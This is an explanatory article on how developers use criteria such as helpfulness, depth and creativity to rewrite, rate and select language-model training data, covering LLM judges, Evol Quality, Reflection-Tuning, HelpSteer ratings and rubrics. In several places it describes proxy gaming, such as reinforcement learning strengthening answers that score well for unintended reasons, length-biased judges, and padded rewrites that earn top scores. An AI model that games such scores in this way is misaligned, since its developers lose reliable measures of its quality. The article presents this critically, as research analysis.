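# Helpfulness, depth, creativity and other quality criteria for selecting and ranking training data

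## What does it mean to choose training data by helpfulness, depth or creativity?

A quality criterion is a named property, such as helpfulness, depth or creativity, that language model developers use to judge example answers before training on them. A developer may have several hundred thousand examples, each an instruction paired with an answer, but want to train on only a few thousand. Having people read them all costs too much, so since 2023 researchers have had another language model do much of the reading, with a short list of qualities to look for. They also use such lists to have a model rewrite weak answers and to score a model's answers during training.

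### From raw text to an assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then goes on to produce text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, and plant breeders' rights.

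Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers keep the next-token objective but train the model only on instructions paired with answers, until it responds to instructions with answers. These pairs are the fine-tuning data, and developers apply the quality criteria mostly to them.

In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then shifts the model being trained towards the kind of answer they chose. Each comparison gives that model an example of what to avoid as well as what to write, while a fine-tuning example only gives it the latter.

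In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a model of human preferences, or from a program that runs a test or checks a final number. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, sorts the training stages by what each one teaches: fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, using a learned judge, and program-checked rewards teach judgment. Lambert says most current innovation is in program-checked rewards. But no program can check whether an answer is deep or creative, so developers still need people's opinions on those qualities, or a model that imitates them.

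In 2023 the paper *LIMA* argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a format, so a fairly small set of examples could be enough. If that were true, the choice of examples would matter a great deal. Lambert thinks the paper left casual readers with the wrong lesson. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but that the gains don't always carry over to harder abilities.

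### Judges, reward models and two benchmarks

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three versions: picking the better of two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. They compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-4 therefore predicted a person's vote about as well as another person did, which is useful but a lower standard than judging correctly.

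Developers can also score answers with a reward model, which they train on many comparisons to give any answer a single number. They can then use that number for selection or reinforcement learning. *JudgeBench* (2024) points out that a reward model scores each answer alone, whereas a pairwise judge reads both answers together. More importantly here, developers write a judge's criteria into the prompt and can change them quickly, while a reward model's criteria are implicit in the comparisons and may never have been stated. The uses of judges and reward models overlap, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes LLM judges as tools for both preference-based training and evaluation.

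Research on data selection often uses two benchmarks scored by a judge model. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. In one, the model being tested must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 replies from 1 to 10, and the model's final score is the average.

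Zheng and colleagues' own results show that such a score can rise sharply while measured knowledge improves little. LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 before fine-tuning and 5.95 after fine-tuning on about 3,000 selected conversations, almost the same as the 6.00 it reached with a set some 77 times larger. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of knowledge, the small set raised its result only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the large set raised it to 47.1. They interpreted this to mean that a small, good dataset quickly teaches a style GPT-4 rates highly, without adding much to what the exam measures.

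AlpacaEval compares a model with a fixed baseline model. Both answer the same 805 instructions, and for each one a GPT-4-based judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model level with the baseline gets 50%. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the AlpacaEval version, because version 2 has a much stronger baseline. *Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) reports that WizardLM-13B scores 89.17% on version 1 and 12.03% on version 2.

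The win rate also moves with length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model itself to be concise, and its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%. Told to give as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers, but levels off for large differences. Setting it to zero estimates how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. The range then shrinks to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. AlpacaEval's developers call it a "quick and cheap proxy for human evaluation" in their documentation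 on PyPI, the Python package index. They advise against using it to decide whether to release a model, and warn that automatic judges may favour style over factuality.

### Where the list came from

An early form of the list appears in LMSYS's *Vicuna*, a March 2023 blog post about a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA. The team had GPT-4 rate answers for "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, and detail", and called the exercise fun and non-scientific. By June, an overlapping group of researchers had added depth and creativity for the MT-Bench judge prompt, bringing the total to six. For maths and reasoning, they used only correctness and helpfulness.

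The agreement figures measure only how often judges chose the same answer overall. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one metric, and suggest that later work separate them. The 85% agreement on which answer is better therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 judges depth the way people do.

In December 2023 the list, written for testing models, was also used to choose their training data. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presented Deita, a method for picking a few thousand fine-tuning examples out of a large pool. ChatGPT scored a small sample of answers, and a smaller model, the quality scorer, learned to predict those scores for the rest. Argilla, a company that makes data tools, later packaged the scoring prompt as *quality_scorer*, with the six MT-Bench criteria in their original order. Liu and colleagues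 judged the finished models partly on MT-Bench, which means they used much the same wording to help pick the data and to grade the models trained on it. They also reported multiple-choice tests and human ratings, which don't share that weakness.

To get answers of varying quality for ChatGPT to score, Liu and colleagues first had it rewrite answers to be more helpful, more relevant, deeper, more creative or more detailed. They did not include accuracy as a criterion. An answer usually gains depth or detail by making more claims, and none of the five criteria makes those claims more likely to be true. Accuracy can affect the result only at the scoring step, if ChatGPT notices the error.

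*Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) still uses the MT-Bench prompt verbatim. Other papers choose their own criteria. *D3* (2025) has a model give each example a single score of 0 or 1 for fluency, accuracy and clarity together, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rates answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. There is still no settled definition of data quality. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, call its meaning "murky" and propose to settle it by experiment, counting a property as quality to the extent that models learn better from examples that have more of it. An answer that reads very well could score poorly on that definition, or the reverse.

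### What the words could mean

Ye and Ng are among the few who define the six criteria. They say a helpful answer solves the user's problem, a relevant one stays on the topic, and an accurate one is free of errors and rests on knowledge with a traceable source. Depth means thoroughness and insight, while level of detail means the amount of information, such as examples and data. Creativity means novel, unconventional ideas or perspectives.

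These six criteria overlap. Zheng and colleagues treat accuracy, relevance and creativity as dimensions of helpfulness, so the list includes both helpfulness and some of its parts. Depth and detail are hard to separate even by definition, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* defines depth as the level of detail and thoroughness. A judge that scores both but treats them as the same quality will count that quality twice. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies depth and creativity to the instruction rather than the answer, so a "deep" example there is one with a searching question.

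Some of the criteria also conflict. If someone asks what year a war ended, a paragraph on its causes adds detail but makes the answer less relevant. *HELM Instruct* (2024), an evaluation framework from Stanford CRFM, gives the example of two answers about smelly gym shoes, where a reader might prefer one for its richer ideas or the other for getting to the point. The framework scores completeness and conciseness separately for this reason. Creativity and accuracy can conflict more sharply. Someone who asks what temperature makes chicken safe to eat needs the conventional figure, and a novel one could make them ill. In a short story, creativity matters more than accuracy, and there are few facts to check.

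The MT-Bench prompt has no rule for such cases. It introduces the six criteria with "factors such as", gives them no weights, and calls for one score. The judge model makes the trade-off itself, perhaps differently for a poem and a tax question, and readers can't tell from the score how it did so.

### Three uses, and the problem they share

Developers use the criteria in three ways. The first is rewriting, which changes the text of the training data. In *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024), for example, a model explains why an answer falls short on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the answer is then revised.

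Rating and selecting leaves the text alone and changes which examples survive. Deita's quality scorer belongs here, as does the 0-or-1 verdict in *D3*.

Rewarding applies the criteria during training, when a reward model or judge scores answers that the model being trained has just written. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), a paper on such scorers, includes a judge prompt with four grades of detail. An answer that gives a simple conclusion without explanation gets the lowest grade, "Not Detailed", even though that is all the user wants for many questions.

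In every case the score is a proxy that developers can measure in place of what they want, which is a model that serves people well. A proxy that is good enough for one purpose can fail at another, depending on how strongly a process optimizes for it. Rewriting revises an answer towards a word such as "deeper" for a few rounds and then stops. Selection optimizes the score directly, but it can only choose among answers already in the pool, which limits the damage. Deita's smaller training sets, for example, held 6,000 examples from a pool of about 300,000. Reinforcement learning lacks this limit because the model keeps producing new answers, and training strengthens whatever scores well, including answers that score well for reasons nobody intended. Lambert calls the reward in this setting "at best a proxy objective" and says the training needs restraints that keep the model from optimizing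 it too far.

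## How do rewriting prompts produce answers of graded quality?

To train a quality scorer, Liu and colleagues needed versions of the same answer at several levels of quality, but most instruction datasets have only one answer per instruction. So they took 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each answer five times, asking each time for a slightly better one. They called the method Evol Quality, after an earlier method that rewrites instructions in a similar way.

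### Evol-Instruct

The earlier method, Evol-Instruct, comes from *WizardLM* (2023), a Microsoft project to produce difficult instructions without paying human annotators, who tire quickly and write mostly easy or moderate ones. Evol-Instruct starts from the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers had generated with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In each round, ChatGPT gets an instruction and one of six rewriting prompts, chosen at random. Five make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding input such as a block of data. The sixth produces a new and rarer instruction in the same domain. ChatGPT then answers the resulting instruction. Four rounds produced about 250,000 instructions with answers.

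Each rewriting prompt is meant to make an instruction only "a bit harder" for AI systems and to add only 10 to 20 words. *WizardLM* explains that the difficulty has to rise gradually because a training set full of extremely complex instructions would harm the model's ability to generalise.

A longer instruction isn't necessarily a harder task, though. Liu and colleagues reused these prompts to train a separate scorer for complexity. One of their examples asks for a birthday wish for someone who loves animals. After some rewriting, the person is fond of "a particular species of fauna, be it canines, felines, avians, or cold-blooded creatures". ChatGPT scored the original 1 for complexity and this version 4, although the task is much the same.

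### The answer-rewriting prompt

For Evol Quality, Liu and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and rewrote the answer. Their prompt gives ChatGPT the role of "Response Rewriter", shows it the instruction and the current answer, and asks it to improve only one of five criteria: helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity or level of detail.

Most of the remaining text comes from *WizardLM*, with "response" in place of "prompt". The result must be reasonable and understandable to humans. ChatGPT must keep any tables and code, try not to become verbose, and add only 10 to 20 words. Each round starts from the previous round's output, so five rounds give six versions, counting the original.

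Each round uses only one request, so the six versions don't form a scale of depth or creativity. According to the documentation for Argilla's *evol_quality*, an open-source implementation, each round picks a request at random, "like the original paper". If all five are equally likely, about a third of answers never get the request for more creativity (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and only about 4% get each request exactly once. ChatGPT might make one answer more detailed three times and never work on the relevance of another. At best, the rounds produce a scale of general improvement, and only if each rewrite improves the answer.

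The prompt also does little to preserve correct content from the previous version. It prohibits ChatGPT from removing tables or code, but not from removing a correct name.

### A book and a poem

Liu and colleagues show two sets of rewritten answers, with four of the six versions in each. One instruction asks for the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s, and the other asks for three new lines for an incomplete poem. ChatGPT scored all the versions of an answer together; scoring them one at a time gave every version the same 4.5.

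| Score | Book answer: words | Poem answer: words | Poem answer: lines of verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 80 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 94 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 124 | 62 | 9 |

The book answer that scored 2 does what the user asked. It gives only the title of a book, *A Matter Of Resistance*, and a long subtitle about social justice and human rights in 1940s India. The version that scored 3 adds that the book is a detailed account and a valuable resource. The version that scored 4 calls it "highly recommended", and the version that scored 5 calls it a "must-read" that covers "the key players, their ideologies, and the impact of their actions", which would be true of almost any book about politics. None of the rewrites adds an author, a publication date, a person or an event.

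The versions that scored 4 and 5 drop "A Matter Of Resistance" and present the subtitle as the whole title. Nothing in any version establishes that the book exists, and ChatGPT had no library catalogue to check when it wrote and scored them. If the book doesn't exist, ChatGPT gave the top score to the version that recommended it most enthusiastically.

The poem answer that scored 2 has three lines and opens with "That filled the morning air", which reads like the continuation of someone else's sentence. The versions that scored 3 and 4 also have three lines, but they introduce them with a sentence and start the verse afresh. The version that scored 5 has nine lines. Some of these may repeat the unfinished poem, which the printed example leaves out, but a user who wanted three new lines would still have to work out which to keep. The top-scored version therefore looks worse than the original,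 at least on relevance.

In both examples, the score rises as the rewriting goes on. Length rises too, except that the poem answer that scored 4 is three words shorter than the one that scored 3. Two examples can't show how closely length and score are linked across all 2,000 answers, but a scorer trained on many sets like these could easily learn to favor longer answers without anyone intending it.

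### What the word limit prevents

The limit stops a single rewrite from turning a one-line answer into an essay, as long as ChatGPT obeys it. However, it applies to each round separately, so five rounds can add 100 words and bring the 28-word book answer to 128.

ChatGPT seems to have broken the limit of 20 added words per round. If the book answers appear in the order ChatGPT wrote them, going from 28 words to 80 takes at least three rounds, from 80 to 94 takes at least one, and from 94 to 124 takes at least two. That makes at least six rounds, but there were only five, so at least one rewrite must have gone over the limit. The poem could have reached nine lines without doing so.

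The limit also applies regardless of what the new words say, so twenty words of praise count the same as twenty words of fact. It doesn't stop ChatGPT from replacing the old content either. One version of the poem has a verse about flowers, which the next version replaces with one about birds.

One way to avoid the padding problem is to start with a good answer and make it worse. *LM-mixup* (2025) has a model turn Wikipedia paragraphs into training examples and keeps those that the model rates 4 or above. The model then writes several degraded variants of each, with less information or less complete reasoning on the same topic. If the model follows the request, the original contains more than its variants, though the method still relies on a model's rating to select good originals.

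### Catching failed rewrites

*WizardLM* treats a rewritten instruction as a failure in four situations:

- ChatGPT judges that it adds no information to the original.
- The answer to it contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often means the model couldn't cope.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The instruction contains phrases copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

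A failed instruction goes back into the pool unchanged for another attempt in the next round.

Argilla applies the last three tests to rewritten answers, with its own list of telltale phrases such as "rewritten response". These tests catch refusals and garbled output. All eight answers that Liu and colleagues print would pass, because none contains an apology or repeats a phrase from the prompt. The test for new information, which Argilla leaves out, is the only one that might have caught the padded book answers. No test enforces the word limit. The rule about "sorry" could also reject good answers, since a short apology to a customer is quite likely to contain the word.

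The documentation for a later version, Argilla's *EvolQuality*, describes no filtering. Users can set the number of rounds, and by default the tool returns only the last version of each answer. With a single version there is nothing to grade, so the rewrite just replaces the training answer.

### Training on the rewritten answers

*Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used rewriting this way two months before Evol Quality appeared. ChatGPT rewrites each example in two stages. It first criticises the instruction on the complexity of the topic, the detail and knowledge an answer would need, any ambiguity, and whether the task involves reasoning, and writes a new instruction and answer. It then criticises the new answer on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and writes a better one. The Evol Quality rewrites don't include accuracy among their criteria, but even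 here ChatGPT checks claims against its own memory.

The follow-up paper, *Selective Reflection-Tuning*, prints the full prompts. They require ChatGPT to explain why the answer "is not good", regardless of its quality, and then write a new one "as detailed as possible", with no word limit. Li and colleagues report that the average Alpaca answer grew from 65.5 tokens to 377.2.

The model that Li and colleagues trained on rewritten Alpaca data wins 76.99% of comparisons against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, while the original Alpaca 7B wins 26.46%. Its average on four question-answering tests is also higher, at 56.18 compared with 50.21. The rewriting may not explain the whole gain, because the new model is built on Llama 2 and the original on LLaMA. Some of the gain may also come from ChatGPT writing better answers than text-davinci-003, which wrote the original ones.

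Length probably helped too, since the average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 396 characters to 1,397. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Guanaco 7B, another model of the same size, averages 1,364 characters and has a win rate of only 46.58%.

*Selective Reflection-Tuning* removes one of these problems in a comparison on the WizardLM data, where ChatGPT wrote both the original and the rewritten answers. GPT-4 judged a model trained on the rewritten data against one trained on the original data. On 218 instructions, the model trained on rewritten data won 150, tied 40 and lost 28. Three people then compared answers to 108 instructions from the same set, and by majority vote the same model won 57, tied 23 and lost 28. People also preferred it, but with about two wins for every loss, compared with more than five when GPT-4 judged. Rewriting the answers seems to account for most of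 the gain. The full method beat a model trained only on rewritten instructions by 143 wins to 24, but beat one trained only on rewritten answers by 72 to 53.

The follow-up also adds a safeguard, which is that the model due for training helps decide which rewrites to keep. For answers, the test is whether the new version makes the instruction easier to guess:

score = perplexity of the instruction given the answer / perplexity of the instruction alone

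Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower score means the answer reveals more about the question. With this test and a similar one for instructions, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 78.88% to 83.48%, while the number of examples fell from 70,000 to about 46,000.

A safeguard like this will tend to favour long answers over short correct ones, even though it never measures length. In one example, the question is what type of sentence "I drove to the store yesterday" is. The answer, "Declarative sentence," is correct and complete, but it scores a poor 0.921 because two words give very little information about the question. In another example, code that reverses a linked list scores 0.148.

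### Rebuilding examples that score badly

Rewriting could also salvage examples that developers would otherwise discard. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues started with about 300,000 examples from five public datasets. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated them for rarity, complexity and informativeness, and the researchers adjusted ratings that seemed inconsistent with those of similar examples. This gave them 123,786 examples rated 0, 1 or 2 out of 5.

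They then combined these examples instead of polishing them individually:

1. They group similar examples, pick representatives of each group, and set aside code, tables and anything else that depends on its exact format.
2. GPT-4o mini decides whether the examples it is about to combine come from the same field, related fields or unrelated ones. The decision determines which three of nine strategies it will use. For the same field, one strategy is to merge complementary facts, while for unrelated fields one is to build a metaphor.
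3. It writes a new instruction and answer for each strategy, then checks whether the key terms have survived, the question makes sense, the context is sufficient and the answer is direct.
4. Each failed check adds a matching repair instruction to the prompt, and GPT-4o mini tries again, up to three attempts in all.
5. A final set of checks and repairs revises only the answer.

This produced 54,888 new examples. The table gives two models' average scores on five benchmarks after training on different data. Every row that involves selection or rewriting uses data from the low-rated pool.

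| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All low-rated examples | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random selection | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Selection by answer length | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| One-to-one rewriting | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Reconstruction | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| All high-rated examples | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Full dataset | 48.7 | 56.8 |

Reconstruction did best for both models. More surprisingly, one-to-one rewriting, the method in the table closest to Evol Quality and Reflection-Tuning, did worse than a random selection of unrewritten examples. This is evidence against the assumption that rewriting an example improves it, but only limited evidence, because there was a single run per model.

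Reconstruction's lead is also uncertain. On Llama, it scores 0.4 points higher than selection by answer length, a gap that could be noise. Yang and colleagues add that reconstruction changes the mix of topics and tasks, so they can't attribute the gain to better examples alone.

Researchers have also studied whether weak pretraining text is worth rewriting. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese text, rewriting good documents raised a 7B model's score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor ones raised it by only 0.5. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that replacing half of a high-quality training set with rephrased low-quality web text improved results by 1.17 points. The rephrased text did well only alongside good text, so the two findings may be compatible.

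Benchmark averages are also weak evidence that the new examples are sound. Yang and colleagues had people check 30 of the reconstructed examples against their sources. The question was clear in 28, but the answer was faithful and consistent in only 18, and 14 passed on all five criteria. In a failure they report separately, GPT-4o mini had to combine facts about La Paz with a question about whether chives look like grass. It invented an international botany conference in the city and asked what the key takeaways would be.

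A successful reconstruction can still depart from the original task. Two of the source examples asked for an email telling colleagues about a week's sick leave. In the reconstruction, the user's message already contains the finished email and asks how to send further updates, and the answer suggests an out-of-office reply. The annotators passed it on every criterion, but it doesn't train a model to write the email.

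## How are answers rated for helpfulness, depth and the other criteria?

Having people rate answers costs far more than using a model. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about $0.67 for each human preference judgment, while scoring an example with GPT-4o costs about $0.005. Rating 300,000 examples would therefore cost about $201,000 with people and $1,500 with a model. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o writes a reference answer here and the score measures how closely each candidate resembles it. But a gap of more than a hundredfold helps explain why developers so often use models.

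### One answer at a time

The simplest method is to show a judge model one answer and ask for a score on a fixed scale. Liu and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, asking for a number from 0 to 5 without reasons. With this method, every version of the book and poem answers scored 4.5. The scores for the complexity of instructions were also close together. On a scale of 1 to 10, four increasingly elaborate requests for a birthday wish scored 8, 8, 7 and 8.

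Scores like these are of little use to a developer who wants the best 6,000 examples out of 300,000. If 50,000 examples tie for the top score, the developer needs another way to choose among them.

The wording of the answer-scoring prompt may explain part of the result. ChatGPT had to rate only accuracy, and the rewriting of the book answer mostly added praise, which doesn't change its accuracy, so equal scores are defensible. The complexity scores are better evidence of bunching, because ChatGPT spread them out when it answered much the same question about all the versions together.

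Ratings also bunch together across whole datasets. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each rate about 300,000 fine-tuning examples. They prompted each model to score the examples from 1 to 10 for rarity, complexity and informativeness, to add an overall rating, and not to concentrate its ratings around one value. They then merged scores 1 to 4 into one level and 9 and 10 into another, which reduced the scale to 0–5.

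Llama and Mistral still gave a large share of the pool a 3, which corresponds to 7 on the original scale. GPT-4o mini's ratings were more spread out. According to Pang and colleagues, asking directly for a score from 0 to 5 doesn't help, because most examples then tend to get a 3.

### Several versions in one prompt

Putting all the versions of an answer into one prompt spread the book and poem scores across a range from 2 to 5. ChatGPT has to rank the versions by quality and score each from 1 to 5, with a 6 reserved for an answer that nobody could improve. The equivalent prompt for complexity changed the birthday requests' scores from 8, 8, 7 and 8 to 1, 2, 4 and 6.

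Showing the judge all the versions together makes small differences easier to detect. But asking for a ranking also pushes the scores apart, and a model that has to rank six nearly equal answers will probably put them in some order anyway. A wider spread of scores therefore doesn't prove that the judge has become better at judging quality. In the book example, the wider spread mostly separated answers with less padding from those with more.

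Joint scores are also relative. A 5 may only mean that an answer was the best of six versions, so the best rewrite of a poor answer can outscore a good answer that was rated alongside better ones. Joint scoring needs several answers to the same instruction, which most data pools don't have.

Human raters seem to benefit from comparison too. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had each person rate two answers to the same prompt, one after the other. In their early tests, this produced better calibrated scores, because a rater who thinks one answer is much better has to leave room on the scale to show the difference.

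### Choosing between two answers

Raters can also say which of two answers is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 such comparisons from the chipmaker Nvidia, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part, and three to five of them judged each comparison. They could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid, but they couldn't declare a tie.

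Agreement between raters reached 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. However, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair of answers and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. The 0.89 therefore applies to the cleaned dataset, and two people reading the same pair for the first time would agree less.

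Different groups of raters also used the scale differently. Ratings from one company's raters, who judged the general, science and code questions, clustered around "better" for one of the two answers. Those from the multilingual raters, supplied by another company, clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

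For rating a whole pool, the main weakness of pairwise comparison is that it says nothing about answers to different prompts. Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes:

probability that A beats B = logistic(score of A − score of B)

A reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose the model gives two poems 3 and 1, and two answers to a tax question 2 and 0. Adding 10 to both tax answers leaves every predicted preference within each pair unchanged, but both now outrank the better poem. Nobody compared a poem with a tax answer, so the training data can't be used to tell which set of scores is right. A developer who sorts the whole pool by such scores could favour certain prompts for no good reason.

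The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Six versions of one answer make 15 pairs, or 30 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

### A separate score for each quality

A single score or verdict doesn't show what the rater liked, so some datasets have a separate score for each quality. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scores four answers to each instruction on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, each from 1 to 5.

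A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback matched people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human preference datasets, more than six points better than other open-source reward models. Adding other open datasets to the training data improved this by 3.1 points with UltraFeedback's overall scores and by 4.2 points with its separate scores for each criterion. The separate scores therefore seem to contain some information that the overall score loses.

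Nvidia's HelpSteer series uses human raters. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the US scored 37,120 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on a scale of 0 to 4. Each answer had only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured. *HelpSteer2* kept the scale and the attributes, but used about 1,000 raters and at least three for each of its 21,362 answers. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people rated the answer.

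The table shows agreement in HelpSteer2, again as weighted kappa, and how closely each attribute followed helpfulness.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | After better guidance and checks | After final filtering | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
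| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues improved agreement partly by clarifying the guidelines, such as how to judge helpfulness when the instruction is unclear. They also removed unreliable raters, kept only the three most similar ratings for each answer, and then dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings were still far apart. These filters removed about half of all ratings. The filtering probably improves the training data, but some of the rise in kappa comes from deleting disagreements.

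Coherence has a low kappa partly because its scores varied little. The average was 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer gets the same rating.

The ratings for correctness and helpfulness, however, were almost the same. Raters may have found wrong answers useless, or they may have scored both attributes from one overall impression. Either way, the five attributes give fewer than five independent measurements.

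The HelpSteer2 raters didn't score depth or creativity. They scored complexity and verbosity, the nearest equivalents to depth and level of detail, and agreed on them much less than on helpfulness. The MT-Bench prompt treats detail as a merit, but verbosity had almost no relationship with helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 ratings.

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia tried replacing the scales with yes-or-no judgments. They argue that five-point scales are hard to calibrate because people disagree about what a 3 or a 4 means. They started from written feedback on the HelpSteer3 answers, in which more than 7,000 people had each explained in a paragraph or so what was good or bad. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned the feedback into judgments such as "code readability: no" and had to cite the passage that supported each one.

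The researchers dropped the 13.8% of judgments that came out as "partially". They then kept a judgment only if every other person who rated that answer had made a similar point. This cut the total from about 1.2 million judgments to around 100,000, mostly at the second step. The matching was deliberately strict, but the loss also suggests that people reading the same answer often comment on different things. The most common themes in the remaining judgments were clarity (which isn't one of the six MT-Bench criteria), accuracy and relevance.

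### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric takes yes-or-no judgments further by listing what an answer to one particular prompt should contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. A judge model decides whether each criterion holds, and the score is:

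score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / total of all weights

The formula ignores minus signs when adding up the weights, so the score is always between 0 and 1. If every weight is the same, the rubric is a checklist.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn at home. The answer recommends cooling it under running water for 20 minutes and then putting butter on it.

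| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says how long to cool it | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | No | 0 |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −4 | Yes | 0 |

The answer earns 7 of 14 points, or 0.5. Without the butter recommendation, it would earn 11, or about 0.79. A blank answer would earn 4 points, or about 0.29, because it doesn't recommend butter.

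A developer can see where this answer lost points, which isn't possible with a single 3 out of 5. But the rubric only covers what its author thought of, so the score wouldn't change if the answer also recommended toothpaste. Scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable either, because 0.79 on an easy rubric may be less impressive than 0.5 on a demanding one.

Rubrics also take more work than a general prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues used training sets with more than 32,000 prompts, each with its own rubric, and the judge has to decide on each criterion separately for every answer.

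### Training a small scorer to rate the whole pool

Liu and colleagues found it too expensive to have ChatGPT score every example. Even to test the one-answer method, they used only 50,000 randomly chosen examples from each pool. Joint scoring would have cost more because ChatGPT would first have had to rewrite every answer five times.

Instead, they trained LLaMA 7B as the quality scorer, using about 12,000 original and rewritten answers. ChatGPT had scored each original together with its rewrites, and LLaMA 7B learned to predict these scores from an instruction and a single answer. It then rated every example in the pool without needing rewrites for comparison.

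Scoring answers one at a time makes relative scores look absolute. During training, a 5 meant "best of these six", but the scorer is given only one answer and has to rate it on whatever usually distinguishes a 5 from a 2, which may be little more than length.

If ChatGPT consistently overrates a certain kind of answer, the scorer will learn to do the same. Random rating errors matter less because the other examples will mostly offset them. The scorer also can't correct for factual errors that ChatGPT missed, because the training scores don't reflect them.

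It also has to rate answers quite unlike its training examples. Pang and colleagues found that the original Alpaca answers are on average about a sixth as long as those in the WizardLM data, which makes up a large part of the pool that Liu and colleagues rated. In conversations with several turns, Liu and colleagues' complexity scorer rates each turn separately and adds up the scores, so a long conversation can outrank a short one even if its individual questions are no harder.

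The quality scorer is still available through OpenDCAI's *DeitaQualitySampleEvaluator* (2025), a tool that gives each example a decimal score from 1 to 6. By default, the instruction and answer together are limited to 512 tokens, so the end of a longer example presumably doesn't affect its score unless the user raises the limit.

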